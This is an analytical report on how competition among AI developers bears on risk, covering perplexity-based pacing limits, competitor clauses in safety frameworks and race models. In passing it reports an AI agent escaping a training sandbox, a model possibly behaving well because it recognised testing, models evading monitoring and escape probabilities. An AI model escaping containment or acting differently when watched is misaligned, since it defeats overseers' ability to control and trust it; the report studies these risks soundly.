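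Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI assistance had made its own research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This estimate bears on competitive conduct because Anthropic decides how much of its research to hand over to Claude. But even a perfect estimate of how much Claude speeds up Anthropic would not show how much Anthropic speeds up anyone else.

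The main outside reviewer of this part of the work is METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because its best model could not do the jobs of even its entry-level researchers. METR found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its original review, METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and that its argument overlooked the chance of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, but it agreed, based on other evidence including its own tests of the model, that the risk was very low.

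METR had much more access for its review of the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

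Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did a lighter review of the August section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

These reviews caught mistakes, which is a good reason to have them. But METR limited each one to a single section on risks from Anthropic's models. It did not check whether Anthropic accelerates its rivals, or whether the benefits of staying at the frontier outweigh that acceleration.

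### Perplexity, and a limit based on it

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to measure and limit the pace of the whole industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted perplexity as a possible measure for shared limits.

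A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its perplexity is calculated by multiplying together the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens, and dividing 1 by the result.

| Token | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
|---|---|---|
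| First | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Third | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Fourth | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Product** | 1/256 | 1/64 |
| **Perplexity** | 4 | about 2.8 |

The fourth root of 1/256 is 1/4, so model A has a perplexity of 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Model B assigns the text a higher probability, so it has a lower perplexity, which is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 1.39 for A and 1.04 for B.

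Developers can take the measurement early, at the end of pretraining, when a model has learned to predict a vast amount of text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. It also sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and, unlike most tests, does not soon reach a maximum score.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2 percent a year and now falls by about 14 percent. The sample is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported that the philosopher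 Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, but doubted this himself.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. For instance, companies might agree not to train a model below a loss of 0.70 until their monitors could catch a given share of attempted sabotage. Altman and Brockman add that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

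An auditor could check a numerical limit, so it would be a real improvement on Pachocki's earlier promise that OpenAI would withhold scaling "as needed". But OpenAI has not yet given a number. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

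Developers do acknowledge the competitive problem. OpenAI argues for shared rules, saying that cautious laboratories would otherwise fall behind. Yet OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* begins its discussion of competition by saying that it "drives progress, gives people choice" and helps prevent a concentration of power. These are fair points about most markets. OpenAI does not estimate how much its own competition has added to the acceleration it now wants to limit.

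### Kaplan's figures and objections

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own and argued against basing a limit on loss alone.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.279 for the February 2025 model. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, is at 0.237. Three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 are at 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. The drop of 0.013 between August and November is more than a third of the drop between March 2023 and February 2025. These values are not comparable with OpenAI's, because the score depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

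Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's own models illustrate this. The table lists their loss alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
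| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three consecutive Claude Sonnet models also had the same loss while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

He also argues that loss is easy to manipulate. A company could change the last stage of pretraining, or train partly for a different objective, and raise its loss without making the finished product worse. Customers do not pay for low loss. A company that wanted to look weak on a capability index would have to either sell a worse product or lie about it.

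Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could game such a limit. A model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gives Z a probability of zero and a Z appears in the test, the product of the probabilities is zero and the perplexity is infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating when a company changes how it trains.

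The most important safety objection to such a limit is Kaplan's expectation that companies would put smaller pretrained models through more intense reinforcement learning, which can reward bad behaviour when someone has designed a task carelessly. His evidence, reported by 机器之心, comes from four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. On an automated audit where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, the smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest and most capable 2.67. Kaplan grants that this evidence is preliminary, because the best-scoring model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested and may have behaved well for that reason.

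OpenAI has a serious concern that a model with better pretraining can do more without writing out its reasoning, so monitoring its written reasoning will reveal less. Kaplan accepts this but thinks better pretraining will also produce better monitors. Neither OpenAI nor Kaplan's company has shown which effect is larger.

These objections count against a limit on loss alone, and Pachocki had proposed "other measurements" as well. Larsen and colleagues favour even a simple version of the limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods under the limit and then advance rapidly when it ended. But the time gained could still be valuable, and companies could improve a poor standard once they had one.

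Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. He has little confidence in computing power as a substitute. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any training run above that level.

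However, perplexity and loss curves show how quickly a company's own models are improving, while OpenAI asked its forecasters in 2023 how a launch would affect the pace of other companies. Answering that requires estimating what the other companies' curves would have looked like without the launch. If several developers regularly published their figures, researchers could at least check whether rivals tend to speed up after a major launch, though a common cause such as cheaper chips might explain the pattern.

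### What changed a decision

The slowdowns of 2026 do not appear to have come from measurements of pace. OpenAI paused in September after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next large pretraining run by at least six weeks to make time for security and alignment research. Neither company said a limit on loss had required it to stop. Anthropic was already using its lowest-loss model internally when Kaplan published the curve.

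Kaplan supports Amodei's idea that a company should wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for research into AI capabilities, so that evaluators can test it first. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who could test models before release.

The decision most clearly traceable to this work was to publish. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hesitated because the figures would show competitors more clearly where it stood, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind".

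## How do developers' safety frameworks treat the conduct of rivals?

Several safety frameworks contain competitor clauses, which tie a developer's safeguards to those of its rivals. In the "Marginal risk" section of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI warns that another company might release a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, which could significantly raise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's framework therefore treats a reckless release as a source of risk when another company is responsible for it.

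OpenAI is also a rival to every other developer, and others may judge their own releases partly against its releases. Each company takes its competitors' conduct as given and works out how much its own safeguards can still achieve. The frameworks therefore treat competition mainly as a reason to adjust safeguards, and until 2026 that usually meant weakening them.

### Six frameworks out of thirteen

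The main study of safety-framework clauses about competitors is *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. It counted thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

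The count is a little generous, because Microsoft and Amazon are less clear cases than the other four companies. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools people already have, including models anyone can download. Amazon makes a similar comparison with existing research and tools, but its only example of a tool is internet search. In the passages the brief quotes, neither company says it would relax a safeguard because of a rival.

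| Developer and version | What the developer looks for | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's model reaches a High or Critical threshold without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in that area |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards |
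| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security have much the same capabilities | Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security level |
| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophe would be possible without Meta's model | The model does not reach Meta's critical threshold |

OpenAI attaches the most conditions to changing its safeguards in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. The clause still drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

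The clause may not last much longer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the whole framework. The clause remains in force as long as the April 2025 version does, but it does not help a company that reaches a threshold before its rivals.

Google DeepMind has repeatedly changed how its framework treats rivals. The first version, in May 2024, did not refer to rivals' models. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, which made nearly all of the framework conditional on what others did. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower statement that its recommended security levels would be of "limited social utility" unless the entire field applied them.

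Meta builds the comparison with rivals into its definition of danger, whereas the other three companies first decide that a model is dangerous and then consider whether a rival's behaviour excuses weaker protection. Under Meta's definition, a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. If two companies applied this test to equally dangerous models, each could truthfully say that the catastrophe would be possible without its own model, because the other's exists. Neither model would be critical, and neither company would have to announce that it had relaxed its protections.

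Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, but they describe a legal case with the same structure. A worker develops mesothelioma, a cancer, after working at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without its asbestos, but some courts would hold all five liable. A developer that adopted a safeguard and later weakened it could be in an even worse position, since it could hardly argue that it had not foreseen the risk.

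### Choosing the baseline

Williams and colleagues object to using a competitor's model as the baseline for marginal risk, but not to marginal risk as such, which is easier to measure than total risk. A developer can instead compare its model with what people can do unaided, with the models of 2023 or with its own previous model.

Few other industries let a company reduce its safety measures because of a competitor's conduct. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it do so because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but their principle, "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Under a competitor clause, the weakest safeguards in the industry can become the standard.

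The argument for the clause is still a reasonable one. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, an expensive safeguard on one's own may protect nobody. Money and staff might do more good elsewhere. The argument works only if the developer gets three judgements right:

1. that the rival's model really has the dangerous capability;
2. that its safeguards really are weaker;
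3. that relaxing one's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

Williams and colleagues found that no framework explained how its developer would make them.

Developers find it hard to judge the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic later described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but that was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available before such trials finish. A company this unsure about its own model knows even less about a competitor's. It may have to rely on published scores, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to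 compare with its own. Developers can get better evidence by cooperating, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they evaluated each other's models, but a reckless rival is the least likely to agree to that.

Safeguards are harder still to observe. Companies keep some secret for security or commercial reasons, and an outsider who tests a model may not see measures taken before its release. Two developers can also reach the same level of protection by different methods, so the absence of a familiar safeguard is weak evidence of poor protection. A developer that underestimates a rival's safeguards will think it has permission to weaken its own. It also has a motive to make that mistake, because safeguards take time and money.

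The judgement about total risk depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which relaxing would do no damage: criminals must know about the more dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. An attacker may use the best-known product, or find a downloadable model too difficult to run. Models with different strengths may be more dangerous in combination.

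For accidents, the number of users matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a poorly protected model gives dangerous medical advice once in every million conversations. A small company whose model has 10 million conversations a week would then give 10 dangerous answers a week. If a large company whose model previously gave almost none relaxes to the same standard, its 100 million weekly conversations add about 100 more. The total is then eleven times as high, although the large company's product is no worse than its rival's.

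The risk of losing control adds up in a similar way. In the brief's example, one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control. If there are two such models and their chances are independent, the probability of at least one escape is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. Two escaped models might also exchange code or strengthen each other's harmful behaviour. OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to rule out relaxing safeguards here, provided the company does the calculation honestly. The clause that allows relaxing them is best suited to misuse by well-informed criminals who can choose freely among models.

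### How standards could slip

Even if companies judged each other perfectly, the problem would remain. Williams and colleagues describe a race to the bottom, in which one careless company lowers the baseline and the others follow to avoid a disadvantage. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival limits this. If two companies both kept such a promise and judged each other correctly, they could not keep driving each other's protections down, because the more careful one could lower its protections only to just above the other's.

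Companies can restart the slide, however, by misjudging each other's safeguards. Suppose companies A and B both begin with safeguards that score 10 out of 10, but each underestimates the other's score by 2 points. A thinks B is at 8, so it drops to 9. B thinks A is at 7, so it drops to 8. A now thinks B is at 6 and drops to 7. Throughout, each company believes it is the more careful of the two.

Standards can also slip without a race. Suppose every developer treats a 5% increase in total risk as too small to matter. Ten such increases, compounding in succession, would raise total risk by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though no developer broke its own rule. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog in slowly heating water, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it "risk creep".

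One remedy is to measure every increase from the same fixed date. The second 5% increase would then bring the total to 10.25% above the baseline and fail the test. Anthropic's current policy does something like this for its threshold on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold covers what a well-resourced team could achieve with a model but would otherwise need a rare specialist to do. The policy's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so later releases by rivals can't make the capability seem ordinary. But this only determines when a model counts as dangerous, and a developer could still cite its rivals when deciding how to respond.

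### Anthropic's exception becomes the rule

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. The first version linked levels of capability to required safeguards. Anthropic wrote that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply.

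Anthropic allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency". Its example was a situation in which a clearly bad actor was scaling AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, and in which AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic made the exception much wider. It could now lower its safeguards if any developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection and so pose a serious risk. The exception no longer required the rival to be malicious or Anthropic's AI to be useful in stopping it. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to the danger. Instead of consulting governments first, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

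This clause was in a footnote, so someone who read only the opening of the policy would have thought its promise unconditional. As late as May 2025, the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed that language. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a later GovAI commentary, that Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short. Under the new version, it starts from a lower level and will adopt the stronger safeguards if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

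The reversal also changes the effect of uncertainty about rivals, which Anthropic will face most of the time. The old clause required Anthropic to identify a careless rival before relaxing its stronger safeguards, so uncertainty was a reason to keep them. Under the new policy, Anthropic is obliged to add safeguards only if it has strong evidence about rivals, and the difficulties that made the old clause risky to invoke make that obligation hard to trigger.

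### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic now divides its safeguards into those it plans to adopt regardless of what other developers do and those it recommends for the whole industry. The latest known version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), lists the two side by side for four kinds of capability. The gap between them depends on how dangerous the capability is.

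For models that could help someone with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's own commitments differ little from the industry recommendation. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, such as software that blocks dangerous requests, and expects to meet that recommendation continuously.

Competition is Anthropic's reason for planning to do less than it recommends for developers in general. The gap is widest for models that could automate AI research, where by Anthropic's own account the danger is greatest. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such models make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably require security at about Level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. It also recommends controls on company insiders,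 including the chief executive. Its own plan is to finish several ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the results. Anthropic could complete all of this substantial work and still fall short of its recommendation. It writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

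Anthropic's separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals with target dates. Anthropic calls them public goals, not hard commitments, and says it will grade its progress openly and try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't achieve it.

Four revisions to Version 3.0 have not restored the commitment to pause. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause development when the policy did not require it. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The May revision changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July, adjusted the threshold for automated research and required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public risk report.

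### What Anthropic promises if rivals behave well

Appendix A of the policy deals with competitors directly. It contains the promises that depend on what they do.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
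| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The last promise is new and works in the opposite direction from the older clauses, because a rival's good conduct can raise Anthropic's standards. The two promises to delay are harder to trigger. "Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Doubling is hard to reach because progress compounds. If a normal year multiplies the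 effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

In a post on the policy's details, Mowshowitz points out that the appendix does not cover a strong competitor with worse safety measures when Anthropic lacks a significant lead, and calls this the most likely scenario. One such rival is enough to cancel both promises to delay, since one requires Anthropic to have a clear lead and the other requires all its competitors to be careful. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

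Anthropic's policy does make it harder for the company to rely on rivals' behaviour without saying so. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, but decides to proceed partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument from marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, can approve it themselves.

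This is an improvement on a footnote. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra approval but would require it for any substantial increase in capabilities. The competitive analysis is also limited, because Anthropic has to compare itself with its rivals but doesn't have to estimate how far its own releases and spending made them faster or less careful. Its February risk report mentioned that effect only as a caveat.

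### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic presents the redesign as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast development moves, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had worked in some respects. It had pushed the company to build better safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger and persuade governments to act. Instead, the evidence was ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the higher safeguards looked very hard for one company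 to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards in a way it could easily meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

Rivals are only part of this explanation, since the ambiguity of biological tests would trouble even a company with no competitors. RAND describes its highest level of security, Level 5, as "currently not possible". An agreement among developers would not by itself make Level 5 possible, but it could give them all time to work towards it, so competition still matters.

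Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, defends the change mainly by arguing that rigid promises can do harm. A company can rarely tell years ahead which safeguards will be worth adopting, so it may bind itself to the wrong ones. He would feel differently if there were broad political support for treating AI like nuclear power and slowing it as much as safety required. Without that support, he fears that "overreaching" can do damage. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, since that might force it to pause. On this view, a risk report is more likely to be candid if it can't block a release.

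The point about candour is strong, but version 3.0 reduces the bad incentive without removing it. Anthropic's executives can still avoid a vote by the board and the Trust if they conclude that industry-wide risk is not high, or that marginal risk played only a minor part in their decision. A vote is a much milder consequence than a pause, so the temptation to reach those conclusions should be weaker.

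Jared Kaplan went further than the old clause's claim that the added risk would be small. In remarks quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he said it made no sense for Anthropic to stop and lose its relevance if others were going ahead and Anthropic was "not actually contributing any additional risk". Anthropic would add no risk only if another powerful model created no new chance of an accident or an escape, and if Anthropic's progress did not affect its rivals' progress.

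Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it wouldn't keep its old promises, but that it broke them and should be trusted less as a result. He read the earlier clause as an emergency measure, whereas the new policy makes restraint depend on others from the start. Anthropic might now be the first company to cross a threshold without the recommended safeguards. He also objects that Anthropic judges the strength of its own safety arguments, and that doing as well as one's rivals is little comfort because "reality does not grade on a curve".

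Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about how firm its earlier commitments were. Oliver Habryka, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Defenders reply that the company always reserved the right to revise it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0 of the policy, concedes that many staff, Thomas included, had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they were, and says this showed poor judgement. This admission from a supporter of the revision is better evidence than either side's reading of the text.

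Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later changed their minds. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would cause a scandal and publishing a report that admits high risk probably would not. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old clause would have let it continue anyway by arguing, perhaps wrongly, that its marginal risk was small. They would rather Anthropic change its policy openly than do that.

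Their strongest criticism is that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic argues, the company should press harder for regulation than it had by early 2026. They also suggest promises that would barely weaken its position in any race, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Mowshowitz adds that Karnofsky's case partly undermines itself, because his argument that governments find it easier to require what companies already do is a reason for companies to commit themselves to more.

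Chris Painter of METR approved of the emphasis on public reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could increase gradually without the old thresholds to set off an alarm. However imprecise, those thresholds would at least have required someone to stop and decide.

Mowshowitz predicted that "you should see the other guy" would become an excuse for proceeding at almost any level of risk, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever took an extended pause that significantly hurt the company. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next large pretraining run by at least six weeks. Six weeks may be too short to count as extended. But Anthropic slowed down after giving up its general promise to do so, which is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can show restraint without binding itself in advance.

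## How good is the evidence that competition between developers raises risk?

Showing that competition raises risk requires evidence that rivals make developers faster or less careful, and that this makes serious harm more likely. There is fairly good evidence that rivals speed developers up, much of it from the developers' own executives. There is far less evidence that this makes serious harm more likely. Nobody can rerun the past few years with a single developer, so that part depends mostly on mathematical models and expert opinion.

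### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Later modellers often cite their model, which uses these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters a lot and that skimping on safety gains a team little.
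- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI, if it wins, works without causing a disaster.
- *e* is enmity, which runs from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so adding safety always reduces a team's lead. Each team values its own successful AI at 1, a rival's successful AI at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

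Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it also raises the chance of disaster by *ε* in the cases where it wins, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If every team chooses this level, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The probability of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

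For example, suppose two teams both start at a safety level of 0.8, with *µ* and *e* both equal to 1. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 and loses 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so both teams make the cut. They keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each wins only one time in five, so a team loses only 0.002 from the same cut. They keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

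The formulas for other cases give these probabilities of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger in every column. Knowing more about capabilities increases it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead. More teams usually increase the danger. The one exception is that extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams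 that gamble.

We can't use these percentages to estimate how much danger competition adds in the real world. In this model, a team with no rivals would choose perfect safety, because safety only slows it down and it has nobody to beat. The model's assumptions therefore make competition the source of all the danger. Real AI may be dangerous even if a careful monopolist builds it, and some safety work improves a product without slowing its development. The teams in the model also choose only once, so none can respond when another becomes more careful.

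### Does each extra firm make the race worse?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

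The model also has a critical number of firms. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer firms than this, but when there are more, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the University of Chicago school where two of the three researchers work. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. More resources per firm always speed up AGI, but they make it safer when the number of firms is below the critical number and more dangerous when it is above.

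In this model, if one company can convincingly commit itself to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Such a promise changed nothing in the simple table of two developers, because the other developer did better by being fast either way. The benefit in this model depends largely on whether rivals believe the promise. Anthropic's old commitment to pause might have slowed them, but they knew that the company could revise it, as it did in 2026.

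The result about extra firms assumes that being first is enormously valuable, that money spent on speed is unavailable for safety, and that the industry's total resources are fixed. But a new laboratory that raises its own capital adds to that total.

One of the same researchers had reached a different conclusion a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each choose how tightly to restrict their own technology. Looser restrictions make a player's technology more powerful, and so more likely to win the prize, but the loosest restrictions any player chooses determine everyone's risk of catastrophe. A single developer would be more careful than two competitors, but adding competitors beyond two reduces recklessness, because a small increase in power is less likely to decide who wins.

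If the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe, the temptation to be reckless in Polborn's model is roughly proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This factor falls from 0.25 for two players to about 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. But Polborn's full condition implies that a third player increases the temptation if the prize is larger than the loss from a catastrophe. Some executives may well value winning the race to AGI that highly.

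Risk is fairly consistently higher with competition than without it in these models, but whether adding a fifth developer raises it further depends on what the extra rival changes. In Polborn's earlier model, another rival makes each player's extra power less decisive, whereas in the Chicago model it takes resources that a larger firm would have used partly for safety.

### How large could the effect be?

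*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three laboratories, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this model, competing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A common limit on the share of computing power they devote to making AI more capable would lengthen the race to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

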